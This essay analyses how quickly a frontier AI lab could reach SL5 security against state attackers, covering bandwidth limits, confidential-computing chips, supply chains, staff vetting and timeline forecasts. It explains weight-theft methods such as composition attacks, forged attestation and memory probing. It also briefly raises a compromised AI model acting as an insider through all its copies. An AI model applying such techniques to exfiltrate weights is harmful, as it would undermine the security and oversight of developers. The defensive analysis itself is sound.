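Thiergart and colleagues let each lab choose its own bandwidth limit. If the weights take up five terabytes and the limit is 10 megabits per second, copying them would take 8 × 5,000,000,000,000 / 10,000,000 = 4,000,000 seconds, or about 46 days. Over an ordinary data centre link of 100 gigabits per second, it would take less than seven minutes.

A thief could take less than 46 days by shrinking the weights first. Storing each number less precisely can cut a model to a quarter of its size with only some loss of quality. The table compares the limits and shows how much ordinary text each would let through, assuming four bytes per token.

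| Limit | Full copy (5 TB) | Shrunken copy (1.25 TB) | Text the enclave can send |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 megabit per second | 463 days | 116 days | 31,000 tokens per second |
| 10 megabits per second | 46 days | 12 days | 310,000 tokens per second |
| 100 megabits per second | 4.6 days | 28 hours | 3.1 million tokens per second |

These times assume that the thief uses the whole connection, which would stop everyone else's work and reveal the theft. If the thief could use only a tenth of it unnoticed, every copy would take ten times as long.

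The last column shows why labs will want a higher limit. At 10 megabits per second, about 6,000 AI agents could each send 50 tokens per second out of the enclave, and a lab automating its research may want many more. Thiergart and colleagues suggest keeping the model's reasoning inside and sending out only its answers. If nine tenths of the tokens are reasoning, the same connection could serve about 60,000 agents. They also suggest sending out only a plan for an experiment, which a weaker model outside the enclave would carry out.

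The limit works only if the thief has no other way to get the data out. A few drives could hold all five terabytes, and a lab that trains at several sites has to let drives leave the building. Encryption protects those drives as long as the thief can't get the keys. The limit also doesn't apply to incoming data, so an attacker could still sabotage a model by poisoning its training data.

The bandwidth limit also doesn't protect small files. Thiergart points out that the secret to a better training method can be a couple of lines of code. At 10 megabits per second, a ten-kilobyte file leaves the enclave in less than a hundredth of a second. A thief may not even need to enter the enclave, because researchers discuss such methods and write the code for them elsewhere. To protect those secrets, a lab also has to isolate the rest of its research network, including every office where people work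 on it.

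## Chips, encryption equipment and their supply chains

Even with guards and an isolated network, a lab still has to trust the computers inside. From SL4 upwards, RAND wants dedicated hardware at the most critical points, because it trusts neither software nor general-purpose hardware there. This is a serious objection to relying on AI to shorten the build-out, because even if AI rewrote all of a lab's software and proved much of it correct, the lab would still have to wait for equipment.

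RAND's reason is that a state may have many zero-days. Monitoring software and a second layer of defence can work well against an attacker with two zero-days, but an attacker with 50 can disable the monitoring and then break through each layer in turn. A limit built into a simple circuit is much harder to remove, because no message can reprogram the circuit.

AI audits partly solve this problem, since a state that knew of 50 usable flaws in a lab's code may have far fewer after the lab has searched and rewritten it. But the lab can't know how many are left. Correct software also can't stop someone from attaching a probe to the computer it runs on.

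### What the SL5 draft wants from an AI chip

An AI accelerator receives its tasks from a host computer, whose ordinary processor (CPU) also runs the operating system. Normally the host can read the accelerator's memory, so an attacker who takes over the host can copy the weights. Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators that protect the weights even when an attacker controls the host.

Such a chip needs a root of trust, a small protected part that holds a secret key from the day of manufacture. When the chip starts, the root of trust checks that the manufacturer has signed the firmware, and blocks it from running if not.

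The same key allows attestation, a signed proof of what the chip is running. The chip calculates a short fingerprint of its firmware and settings and signs it. A separate computer sends the chip the key that decrypts the weights only if the signature is valid and the fingerprint is on an approved list.

The accelerator must then block the host's access to its memory before it decrypts anything, and encrypt whatever it sends out before the host can read it. It must also encrypt its traffic with other accelerators. It needs tamper protection wherever data is unencrypted, including in the circuits that do the calculations. A chip that detects tampering might erase its keys.

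Security engineers call this general approach confidential computing. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed in 2024 that it was an important next step for protecting weights and feasible in the near term. For SL4, RAND added the conditions that the chip may run only audited and signed code, the key that decrypts the weights must never leave the protected area, and nothing may come out except the model's response.

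Signing each program separately isn't enough to meet that last condition. Suppose a chip has one approved operation that multiplies a table of weights, W, by any input the host supplies, and another that returns the result. The host can supply an input eⱼ that is all zeros except for a 1 in position j. Then

W × eⱼ = column j of W

If the table has 10,000 columns, the host can copy all of it with 10,000 requests. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and say current chips have no mechanism to prevent it. A chip could refuse any sequence of operations that isn't on an approved list. Or engineers could combine the operations into one program, called a fused kernel, that never reveals the intermediate results.

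### What current chips provide

The table compares the draft's requirements with Blackwell, the generation of NVIDIA accelerators (GPUs) that the draft discusses. It draws on the draft and on NVIDIA's own account, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025).

| Feature | What the draft requires | What Blackwell provides |
|---|---|---|
| Root of trust | A key fixed in the chip, and signed firmware | Both |
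| Attestation | Signed proof of what the chip is running | Yes, with checks that also rely on the CPU |
| Isolated memory | The accelerator shuts out the host by itself | Only with a CPU that has its own protection |
| Encrypted links | All traffic between accelerators | Traffic among up to eight GPUs |
| Tamper protection | Wherever data is unencrypted | Protection against basic physical attacks only |
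| Approved programs | Every program signed, with no harmful combinations | Signed firmware; other checks depend on the CPU |

NVIDIA has since closed part of the gap in encrypted links. Its Vera Rubin system, announced in January 2026, encrypts the links among 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in one rack, according to VentureBeat. NVIDIA lists the system's chips as in full production. But the draft calls for accelerators that stay secure even if a CPU is compromised, and bringing the CPUs into the protected area doesn't achieve that. A large training run also needs many racks, and the traffic between them needs protection.

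The weights are still unencrypted in the GPU's memory. *CloakLM* (2026) explains that Hopper and Blackwell restrict who can read this memory but don't encrypt it, because the chip reads the weights constantly and decrypting them each time would slow it down too much. The memory is in the same package as the processor, so an attacker can't reach it just by clipping a probe to a cable. NVIDIA's threat model excludes attackers who open the package to reach the memory, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025). An OC5 attacker may well be able to do this.

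Confidential computing now slows models only slightly when they run, despite its earlier reputation for being slow. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) tested one eight-GPU machine with the protection on and off. With well-configured software, the protected machine ran models 1% to 3% slower and trained them 10% to 13% slower. At those rates, a 100-day training run would take up to about two weeks longer. They didn't measure training across several machines, which is how labs train frontier models.

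Poor configuration made the performance penalty 30% to 40%. Encryption added at least 12 microseconds to every command the CPU sent, and a small test program sent about 181 commands per step. Sending them one at a time made each step take 2.41 times as long as it did without protection, while bundling them into one command reduced this to 1.04 times. AI can do this kind of tuning, so slow software shouldn't delay a lab for long.

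### Attacks on confidential computing

Asad and Grunseid measured only speed and assumed the security held. In October 2025, other researchers showed how to break that security with equipment costing under $1,000, when earlier work had estimated about $170,000 for a similar setup. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) describe using secondhand parts, tweezers and a soldering iron to fit a small board between a server's memory and its CPU, which let them watch the encrypted data passing through.

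Encryption should have made that data useless, but these server CPUs always encrypt the same data at the same memory address in the same way. When an Intel CPU signs an attestation, it fills a small table with numbers and then looks up some of them. The secret key determines which ones. The researchers recovered the key from a single signature by recording the encrypted form of each entry as the CPU wrote it, then watching which entries it read back.

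With the attestation key, researchers could make any computer pass for a protected Intel machine. They also passed off another computer's NVIDIA attestation as their own and ran AI programs without protection while every check succeeded. At a lab, a spy could use a forged attestation to request the key that decrypts the weights.

According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, NVIDIA aims to protect both memory and the link to the GPU against boards like the one used in this attack. But Blackwell relies on an Intel or AMD CPU, and both CPU makers consider such attacks out of scope. Intel has told the researchers that no update can fix the encryption in its current CPUs. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the attack came only weeks after two others.

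The attack requires someone to open a server and control its operating system, so a lab that controls its own buildings is better placed to prevent it than many users of these chips. Chuang and colleagues also suggest releasing secrets only to specific CPUs known to be in secure places. A spy would then have to extract a key from one of the lab's own approved machines.

Some attacks don't need physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan server processors. It exploits a firmware flaw to run code on the part of the chip that handles security, then reads the secret from which the chip derives its attestation keys. Since that secret is built into the chip, the owner presumably can't replace it with an update.

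*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* cites a dozen studies since 2022 that found flaws in the AMD and Intel protections on which NVIDIA's depends. So moving a guarantee into hardware doesn't make it certain. Much of what people call hardware security is also firmware, which AI can audit much as it audits other software if the manufacturer provides the source code. RAND requires a firmware audit at SL4 and called GPUs and network cards a particularly large gap.

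### From a request to an installed chip

A lab that wants a feature its chips lack usually has to persuade a chip maker to add it. Thiergart and colleagues say the feature must be in the design before tapeout, when the maker sends the finished design to the factory. They recommend asking for it at the architecture stage.

The times in this table are rough judgements for a project that goes smoothly.

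| Stage | Months | What AI could shorten |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the chip maker | 3 | Writing the requirements |
| Architecture | 6 | Comparing and simulating options |
| Detailed design and verification | 15 | Much of it |
| Manufacture of the first chips | 4 | Very little |
| Testing | 4 | Writing tests and diagnosing faults |
| Volume production, delivery and installation | 6 | Very little |

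The stages add up to 38 months, so a lab that requested chips in December 2026 would get them in February 2030, after the SL5 Task Force's window of 2028/2029. If AI made design and verification three times as fast, the total would fall to 28 months and the chips would arrive in April 2029. Even if design and verification took no time, the other stages would take 23 months.

AI has already shortened parts of chip design. Google reported in 2021 that its AI could lay out blocks of a chip in under six hours, a job that took engineers months. Other researchers have disputed whether the comparison was fair, and layout is only one of many design tasks. AI that writes code, tests and proofs should also help with verification, because engineers describe circuits in languages much like programming languages. But none of this yet shows that AI gets a whole accelerator to customers sooner.

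Better verification might save more time by preventing mistakes than by finishing early. If engineers find a serious fault in the first chips, they have to correct the design and repeat manufacture and testing, which adds eight months at the times in the table. Even with AI, a factory can't skip the hundreds of steps that turn a disc of silicon into chips.

Product cycles can also increase or cancel out the time saved. NVIDIA releases a new generation of chips roughly once a year, and a feature that misses one generation has to wait for the next. Finishing a feature two months earlier could therefore bring its release forward by a year or make no difference. A lab that designs its own accelerators, as Google does, can set its own priorities but still has to wait for the chips to be manufactured.

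NVIDIA's record is a little more encouraging than the draft's advice. Its engineers requested the features for confidential computing late in the development of the H100, a Hopper GPU, and still got them into the chip. But they could build on earlier GPUs, which had a protected memory area to stop people from copying films. The engineers had already adapted that area into a partial form of confidential computing.

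But even after the late start, Hopper lacked some of the encryption the SL5 draft calls for. Traffic between the GPUs was unencrypted in its eight-GPU mode, and Nvidia added that encryption only with Blackwell.

The confidential computing software reached customers later than the first chips did. The H100 began shipping in 2022, but the document history in Nertney and Mandakolathur dates early access to the software to July 2023 and general access to February 2024. NVIDIA used the seven months between those releases partly to improve performance and to allow time for security problems to emerge. AI could probably have shortened this wait more than any of the factory work, since it is good at tuning software and searching for flaws.

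A lab starting now may also already be partway through the table. The SL5 Task Force includes representatives of chip makers, so some of these features may already be in a future design. But Thiergart and colleagues still list it as an open question whether suitable accelerators will arrive in time.

### Encryption between buildings

A lab with an isolated network spanning several sites also needs network encryptors, boxes that scramble all traffic leaving one building and unscramble it at the next. Thiergart and colleagues require two in a row at each connection, from different suppliers. The second box adds little security if it shares a weakness with the first, and two suppliers may well have used the same encryption library.

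Each encryptor needs validation to Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, a US government standard for cryptographic equipment. An approved laboratory tests the device, and NIST, the US standards agency, reviews the results. In recent years validation has commonly taken more than a year, much of it spent waiting in NIST's queue. AI can prepare the documents and find faults before the laboratory does, but it can't move a product up the queue.

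The delay matters less if the lab buys an encryptor that has already passed validation, because it then waits only for delivery and installation. A lab that needs a faster encryptor than anyone has validated would have to wait for the whole process. A lab that keeps its first weight enclave and the people working on it at one site doesn't need encryptors between buildings, so they needn't delay the enclave.

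Validation applies to a particular version of a product, so it can also conflict with fast patching. If AI finds a flaw in an encryptor, the corrected version generally needs another review. Security fixes have a quicker route, but the lab may still have to choose for a time between a validated device with a known flaw and a repaired one that hasn't been validated.

Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether FIPS Level 3 is good enough against a state. If the US government cooperates, a lab might instead get encryptors that the National Security Agency has certified to a higher standard. Thiergart and colleagues also aren't sure that several encryptors in a row can make a long-distance connection safe.

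### Checking what arrives

Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker who alters a chip during manufacture can bypass every other protection, even if the chip's design is flawless. They want the lab to test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery, to confirm that the host can't read protected memory, that attestation works and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. Critical components also need physical inspection, with X-rays, materials analysis and electrical tests.

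Testing a sample works much better for finding common faults than for finding a few altered chips. If a share f of the chips is bad, a sample of n chips finds at least one with a probability of about

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Suppose a lab receives 100,000 accelerators. If 1,000 of them are bad, testing 300 has a 95% chance of finding at least one. If a spy has altered only ten, the chance is 3%, and the lab would have to test about 26,000 to raise it to 95%.

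AI could make such large samples practical by comparing X-ray images with those of a known good chip. If each scan took ten minutes, ten machines running 16 hours a day could scan 26,000 chips in about four weeks. People would still have to unpack, handle and guard the chips. An X-ray might reveal an extra component on a circuit board, but it could easily miss a small change among billions of transistors.

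At SL5, RAND wants staff to keep inspecting equipment after delivery, checking every device on the isolated network about once a week for drill holes, replaced cables and hidden bugs. Cameras and AI could detect changes since the last visit, but someone still has to open the cabinets.

The lab also has to know who made the parts. The draft extends this to the lab's suppliers' suppliers and calls for alternative suppliers where possible. AI can compile the list of suppliers from contracts and shipping records, but it can't make a small factory abroad answer questions. It also can't create a second source of the most advanced chips, which very few factories can make.

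Nevo wants the US government to map these supply chains, publish lists of trusted suppliers and perhaps stockpile critical components. He also wants it to share protections against tampering that it has kept secret. If a proven design already exists, releasing it could save more time than having AI invent another.

### What a lab could use sooner

The quickest way to improve a chip is to update its firmware. An update could fix a flaw or add a check that operations run in an approved order. Thiergart and colleagues point to Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that includes such a check and protects the accelerator without relying on the CPU to be secure. With the maker's help, AI might get such an update ready in months. The maker would have to sign the update, because the accelerator accepts only firmware its maker has signed. Firmware also can't add a missing circuit or protect unencrypted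 memory from a probe.

A lab can do more by itself if it limits the accelerators to running a few fused kernels. AI is well suited to writing these kernels and helping to prove that they can't leak weights. A finished model could run this way for months with few changes. Research would be much harder to do this way, because researchers constantly try new calculations and each would need a new proof. On Blackwell, the lab would still have to trust the CPU to keep other programs off the accelerators.

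The lab could put a simple device between the accelerators and everything else that accepts only a few kinds of request. RAND suggests using a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits the buyer can configure. The lab can buy one today, so it doesn't have to wait for a factory to make a new chip. AI could help write the configuration and prove that it lets through only permitted requests. This work might take a few months in all. Such a device, together with a limit on outgoing data, makes the weights hard to steal over the network. It doesn't protect against someone who gets past it to the accelerators, and someone with physical access might be able to reconfigure it.

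RAND wants hardware to enforce the critical guarantees, but at SL4 much of that hardware is simple, such as slow cables, one-way connections for logs, and FPGAs at the boundary. A lab can install these in months, and AI can help with the engineering, which weakens RAND's objection as an argument about time. The objection has more force at SL5, because the draft calls for accelerators that resist physical attack, which no device at the boundary can provide.

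Until those chips arrive, a lab can guard ordinary ones. It could lock Blackwell servers in a shielded rack and require two people to be present whenever it is opened. An attack like TEE.fail would then need both people to cooperate, or one to deceive the other. Guarding doesn't protect against a chip that someone altered before delivery. It also gives up the main advantage of tamper-resistant hardware, which is that the lab doesn't have to trust everyone who can touch it.

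## Vetted staff and insider risk

Having two people guard a server rack fails if someone recruits both of them. Software access rules have the same weakness, since they can't stop an employee who is allowed to use the weights. Nevo's list of attacks, taken from RAND, includes bribing or extorting staff and planting a spy among job applicants. Without needing a zero-day, a bribed engineer could approve a program with a hidden weakness to run in the weight enclave, or a coerced technician could attach a probe to a server.

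Vetting is meant to identify people who might become insider threats. An engineer with large debts is easier to bribe, and a researcher whose parents live under a hostile government is easier to threaten, though neither fact shows disloyalty. A planted applicant may have neither vulnerability, so investigators also have to check that applicants' life stories are true. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* suggests that labs adapt the US government's vetting guidelines for their most sensitive jobs. The guidelines cover foreign influence, foreign preference and financial vulnerability, among other things.

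Even thorough vetting misses some people who pose a risk. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) lists several insiders with access to highly classified information, including Ana Montes, a senior analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency who knew the identities of American covert agents while spying for Cuba. People also change after they are hired, so a lab has to keep vetting them.

### Five tiers of staff

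The SL5 draft sorts every job into one of five sensitivity levels (SenL) by how much access the job gives to protected models and critical systems. Everyone fills in a long disclosure form modelled on the SF-86, which the US government uses for security clearances.

| Tier | Vetting | What the employee accepts |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Disclosure form and basic checks | A non-disclosure agreement and monitoring |
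| SenL-3 | Deeper checks | Reporting foreign contacts, and limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Interviews with the employee and with references | Giving notice of travel, and needing a second person's approval for critical actions |
| SenL-5 | The same interviews, then the most intensive monitoring | Special rules for handling weights, and restrictions after leaving |

The lab repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest tier and every 13 months at the highest. At least one SenL-5 employee must help approve any operation on the weights.

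SenL-5 staff may enter a Red Zone unescorted, but everyone else, including SenL-4 staff, needs a SenL-5 escort throughout the visit. Two authorised people must be in the zone at all times. The draft describes SenL-5 as a tier for people who look after the weights, but it also puts every office on the isolated network in a Red Zone. A researcher who never touches the weights would therefore need either SenL-5 vetting or an escort to work in one of those offices, which could make the top tier much larger than its description suggests.

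### Whether a lab can vet its own staff

Thiergart and colleagues call their vetting tiers the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearances, but leave open whether private vetting is good enough for SL5. A company can check degrees, court records and references, but it can't search an intelligence agency's files, which might be the only way to catch an applicant with a convincing false history supplied by a foreign state. Private vetting alone is therefore probably too weak against OC5. The two-person rule partly compensates by preventing a spy from acting alone.

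A lab can't simply apply for government clearances instead. According to RAND, a person needs both a sponsoring US agency and a job that requires access to classified information. A lab with a classified contract could get some of its staff cleared. Otherwise, the government could share what it knows about particular applicants, or Congress could pass a law that gives labs access to better background checks.

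In June 2026 the president issued a memorandum, NSPM-11, directing the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies, which could include help with vetting staff. An agency that did the checks could keep secret information to itself and give the lab only a recommendation.

### How long a clearance takes

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out most US background investigations. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment and news site for people with clearances, reported the average processing times that DCSA presented in September 2026 for defence contractors' employees. The last column is a rough judgement.

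| Stage | Top Secret | Secret | What AI could shorten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initiation | 20 days | 21 days | Finding gaps in forms |
| Investigation | 97 days | 59 days | Searching records, arranging interviews and writing reports |
| Adjudication (the decision) | 126 days | 117 days | Summarising files and sorting out simple cases |
| Total | 243 days | 197 days | |

ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) reports that the total time for a Top Secret clearance was 227 days in the last quarter of 2025. That figure excludes the slowest tenth of cases, so the difference doesn't show that the process has slowed down.

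Government-wide averages are shorter. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), from the officials who oversee vetting reform, gives 148 days for high-risk jobs in early 2026, again excluding the slowest tenth of cases. But ClearanceJobs' *A Simple Data Change Could Transform the Security Clearance Process* (2026) points out that these averages include many military recruits. The contractor figures are therefore a better guide for a lab.

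Older figures on security clearance times are unreliable. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) checked a sample of timing data from 2024 and found 86% of it inaccurate. Much of what the government reported to Congress and the public for 2020 to 2024 made the clearance process look faster than it was.

### Which parts AI can speed up

AI is best suited to the forms and record checks. In *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*, DiMolfetta (2026) quotes an official at the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) on using AI to make "little tiny decisions" and then bring them to a human. The drop from months to hours can apply only to some checks, because the average Top Secret investigation still took 97 days three months later.

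Using AI to correct application forms would save little time. DCSA rejects only 2.9% of applications as incomplete, and resolving a rejection takes 12.5 days on average. If AI prevented every rejection, the average case would finish about nine hours sooner.

Interviews are harder to shorten. DCSA wants to make video interviews the default, which saves travel, and AI can suggest questions and write up the answers. But an investigator still has to find a former colleague who is willing to talk and judge whether that person is holding something back. Checking records from abroad can be even harder to speed up. AI can translate a foreign university's reply within seconds, but it can't make the university reply. A foreign state that planted the applicant may also have fabricated the records.

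Adjudication now takes longer than the investigation. Even if AI cut the first two stages to zero days, a Top Secret clearance would still take 126 days. How far AI could shorten adjudication depends on why it is slow. Contractors were still asking DCSA for the root causes in March, according to the minutes of a government and industry committee (NISPPAC, 2026). If most of the 126 days are spent waiting in a queue, AI could help a lot by preparing files and settling easy cases. An automated service called eVetting, used by 39 agencies, already settles some of these.

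A frontier researcher who studied in two countries and has relatives in a third is unlikely to be easy to vet. DCSA (2026) also promises in its strategic plan that "people will own every trust decision." A lab that does its own vetting can decide faster, but it takes on the risk of a bad decision.

A lab learns something from an employee's year of reliable work that it can't learn in a week, and AI can't speed that up either. The SL5 draft permits provisional access during vetting if the lab adds other safeguards. The government does something similar, and in spring 2026 its preliminary decisions for high-risk jobs took about 24 days. Provisional access lets an employee start useful work early, but a spy could use it too, so a lab should be reluctant to give it to anyone who handles the weights.

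### What automation did to the backlog

The US government's backlog of investigations fell sharply in 2025, but the available figures don't show that AI was the reason. It fell from 291,200 cases in September 2024 to 222,700 in April 2025, and Smith (2025) reports that DCSA credited procedural changes proposed by a special team. The Performance Accountability Council's *FY26 Q1 Personnel Vetting QPR* (2026) puts the backlog at about 117,000 by the end of 2025 and attributes the improvement to DCSA's reforms. The fastest 90% of Top Secret investigations took 50 days less than in the previous quarter.

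The backlog then grew again, partly because of automation. The government now checks cleared staff continuously with software that searches records and raises alerts, but people have to follow up the alerts that matter. According to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026), alerts waiting for an investigator rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter. This helped push the backlog from 98,000 in January to over 152,000, though the council's main report puts the later figure at 121,000. Requests for new investigations also rose.

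Jamison (2026) reports in *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* that the Department of Homeland Security handled more than 500,000 continuous vetting alerts in a quarter, took an average of 13 days to review them, and rated 92% low risk. But an unresolved alert can stop an employee from moving to a new project. A lab that automates its own checks could have the same problem if it doesn't also hire people to deal with the results.

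New vetting software can also be delayed. The US government has been developing its main vetting system since 2016 and hasn't fully deployed it, according to GAO. A lab has far fewer people to vet and could probably build a simple system in months.

### What an employer may ask and watch

Most frontier labs have their headquarters in California, where the law limits secret background checks. An employer that hires an outside firm to investigate an applicant's character generally has to explain the scope of the inquiry, get written permission and let the applicant request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons, who works on economic espionage, told the Senate that a counterintelligence assessment is "not something that should be shared with the employment candidate," as quoted in Just Security. A planted applicant who read the report would learn what the lab had found and what it had missed.

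State law can limit how labs monitor staff. Illinois requires written consent before a company collects fingerprints or face scans, and Thiergart and colleagues list it as a place where the monitoring they want may not be feasible. Some states also regulate automated decisions about employees, so using AI to speed up vetting can create more legal work.

Congress could exempt a small set of sensitive AI jobs from these rules. Nevo cites nuclear power as a precedent, since US regulators already have special screening rules for nuclear plant workers. Congress could take years to pass such an exemption, even if an AI model drafted it in an afternoon.

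### Foreign nationals

Labs can't avoid the problem by hiring only Americans, because they depend on people with foreign ties. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or had studied abroad. Many of them may now be citizens, but a classified contract wouldn't help a lab vet the rest, because US clearances are generally open only to citizens. The SL5 draft leaves open how to screen non-citizens to an equivalent standard.

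Export law is another obstacle, because showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic suspended access for everyone, including its own foreign employees, until the department lifted the controls on 30 June. A lab that relied on a few foreign engineers to run its security could suddenly lose their help under a similar order.

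Just Security recommends light checks for most employees and the strictest checks for the few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards. This fits the SL5 tiers but conflicts with the rule that anyone unescorted in a Red Zone needs SenL-5, the top tier. Under that rule, a lab with many foreign researchers would have to either vet them all to SenL-5 or let them work outside the isolated network.

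### People who know how states attack

To run these security measures, a lab needs staff who can recognise a foreign recruitment attempt, investigate a colleague fairly and think like a state's hackers. Most people with that experience have worked for a government, and much of what they know is classified. AI can't easily replace them because it learns mainly from public text and, as RAND's experts noted, few top-tier state attacks become public.

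Governments need the same people. In *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*, DiMolfetta (2026) describes the US cyber defence agency trying to rebuild after staff cuts. Nevo wants this agency to develop screening for AI companies as well. The cuts may have made some experienced people available to the labs, but former officials can't share classified knowledge with colleagues who have no clearance. Nevo therefore wants the government to clear key lab employees faster. AI can take over much of the routine monitoring and paperwork, so a small expert team can cover more of the lab.

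### Whether AI leaves fewer people to vet

If AI does most of a lab's research and runs most of its systems, far fewer people need access. This may help more than using AI to speed up vetting. In AI 2027's security forecast, Dean expected about 2,000 people at the leading American company to have privileged access to research secrets (not weights) in 2026. He expected that number to fall to 200 in 2027 as AI automated research, and to about 100 by the end of that year.

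A smaller number could take vetting off the critical path. Suppose one person's vetting takes d months and the lab can start r people a month. Vetting N people then takes about

d + N/r

months. The table assumes that each person takes four months, and shows what happens if AI doubles the number the lab can handle. All these figures are invented.

| People to vet | 40 started a month | 80 started a month |
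|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 54 months | 29 months |
| 200 | 9 months | 6.5 months |
| 100 | 6.5 months | 5.3 months |

Vetting 2,000 people would take longer than the 36 months that new chips take in the earlier invented schedule. Cutting the number of people to 200 would save 45 months, while doubling the pace of vetting would save 25. Cutting below 200 would save little more, because vetting each person still takes four months.

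The two-person rule is also stronger when fewer people have access. Dean assumes that between 0.5% and 1% of the people with access are compromised, based partly on the number of spies in the Manhattan Project. At 1%, a group of 2,000 would contain 20 spies, who could form 190 pairs, while a group of 200 would contain two, who could form only one.

But a smaller group could still include a spy. If each person independently has a 1% chance of being compromised, a group of 200 has an 87% chance of containing at least one spy, and a group of 100 has a 63% chance. Dean also thinks a spy among the 200 is likely. Each person's chance of being compromised might rise as the group shrinks, because a state that had 2,000 possible targets could spend the same effort on 100. Each of those 100 would also matter more, since one person might direct thousands of AI agents.

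The 1,800 people who lose access keep what they know. Dean thinks staff can probably reproduce important secrets from memory, and RAND says research insights are much harder to contain than weights because they are spread across code, documents, messages and people's expertise. Some of the 1,800 may leave angry, and California bars most agreements that would stop them from joining a competitor. But their knowledge goes out of date, perhaps within months if AI is speeding up research. Cutting access works better for the weights because nobody can memorise them.

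AI agents also take over the access that people give up. A lab can record everything an agent does and test it thousands of times, which it can't do with an employee. But a compromised model could act through all its copies at once. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* warns that AI models already have access to classified data and restricted networks. The lab would therefore replace some of its vetting with testing and confining agents.

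Some jobs won't disappear, such as keeping two people in a Red Zone around the clock. That takes 336 hours of work a week, or about ten full-time staff once holidays and sickness are included. Five zones would need about 50 people, not counting anyone who repairs the machines or escorts visitors.

A lab also can't limit access to 200 people until AI can do everyone else's work, and by then its models are already worth stealing. In Dean's scenario, China steals the leading American model in early 2027, before access is limited. A lab could avoid some of this delay by choosing about 300 people likely to keep their access and starting to vet them now. At 40 a month, it would finish in about a year, well before any new building or chips were ready.

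## Forecasts of the total time and one lab's record so far

A few people have forecast how long a lab's whole security programme will take, and their figures range from about 12 months to about five years. Much of the gap comes from different views of where the programme starts and what counts as finishing it. Estimates for each part of the work don't give a finishing date by themselves, because some parts run at the same time and labs start from different places.

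### Where the five-year figure comes from

The "five years" that appears in talks, forum posts and news stories comes from RAND's full report (2024), where RAND wrote that developing and deploying the measures needed against the most capable attackers "may take significant time (e.g., five years)". RAND gave the number only as an example and did not account for AI doing any of the work. If the work took five years, a lab that started when the report was published in May 2024 would finish in May 2029.

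People stated the five-year estimate with more confidence as they repeated it. In February 2024 Jeffrey Ladish, who had worked on security at Anthropic, gave a talk that drew on RAND's interim report. He first said that some of the research might take as long as five years, and that he didn't know enough to judge whether this was right (transcript in Ladish, 2024, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*). A few minutes later he said it could take five years to reach SL5. SecurityWeek's *AI Weights* then reported that deploying the necessary measures could take five years. These all repeat the same estimate, so they aren't independent evidence for it.

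RAND also thought labs could complete most of the easier, urgent first steps within about a year if they made them a priority. These included keeping the weights in fewer places, giving fewer people access and starting an insider threat programme. Two and a half years later, the leading labs still seem to be at or just below SL3, the security level that includes most of those steps. Either the labs gave the steps a low priority or the one-year estimate was optimistic.

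### A national sprint of two to three years

Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, gives a shorter figure in his plan for the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank. He wants the White House to coordinate a national effort over two to three years. By the end, the country would have the tools to raise security to SL5 quickly, but labs might not yet be using all of them.

He wants research on new hardware to reach at least Technology Readiness Level 5 on a scale of 1 to 9. At level 5, engineers have tested the main parts together in realistic conditions, but nobody has a finished product to sell. Full-size data centres would come only after smaller pilots had succeeded. A lab that waited for the end of the sprint would still have to buy equipment, install it and perhaps construct a building.

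So Nevo's figure of two to three years doesn't contradict RAND's figure of five. The two figures aren't independent, though, because Nevo worked on both. His plan includes automated tools for rewriting code and proving it correct, but it has no estimate of how much time they would save.

The SL5 Task Force, led by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), also wants to create the option of SL5 by 2028/2029, but it now allows more time for the last step, deployment. In March 2025, IST wanted labs to be able to deploy SL5 within one to three months of deciding to (IST, 2025). The 2026 draft by Thiergart and colleagues allows six months.

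### Twelve months with superhuman AI

Of these forecasts, only Dean's gives AI a large share of the work. In his scenario, China steals the leading American model in early 2027, and the US government responds by making lab security a top priority. By August 2027, the leading company's AI can do as much hacking work in a day as 250 top professionals. The company goes from SL3 to SL5 in about 12 months, and protecting its research secrets as well takes another three to six months.

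He defines success as a 95% chance of stopping an OC5 attacker who tries to steal the weights in under two months. That is more exact than RAND's "plausibly", but an OC5 operation can last for years. If the attacker could make a fresh attempt every two months, and each had an independent 5% chance, the chance of a theft within k attempts would be

1 − 0.95ᵏ

That comes to about 26% over one year and 46% over two. Real attempts wouldn't be independent, because both sides would learn from each one, but a lab could meet Dean's definition and still be quite likely to lose its weights.

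The 12-month estimate comes from a small poll rather than a schedule. In January 2025, ten participants in a forecasting session considered what would happen if the US government found out that China had stolen a model with top hacking scores. On average, they gave a 33% chance that the government would urgently raise security to SL5 within six months. Dean based his 12-month estimate on this forecast. The same group gave a 42% chance that a data centre on the scale of Stargate, OpenAI's huge American building project, would meet SL5 before 2028. Dean adjusted this figure upwards because his scenario has faster AI progress and more government involvement.

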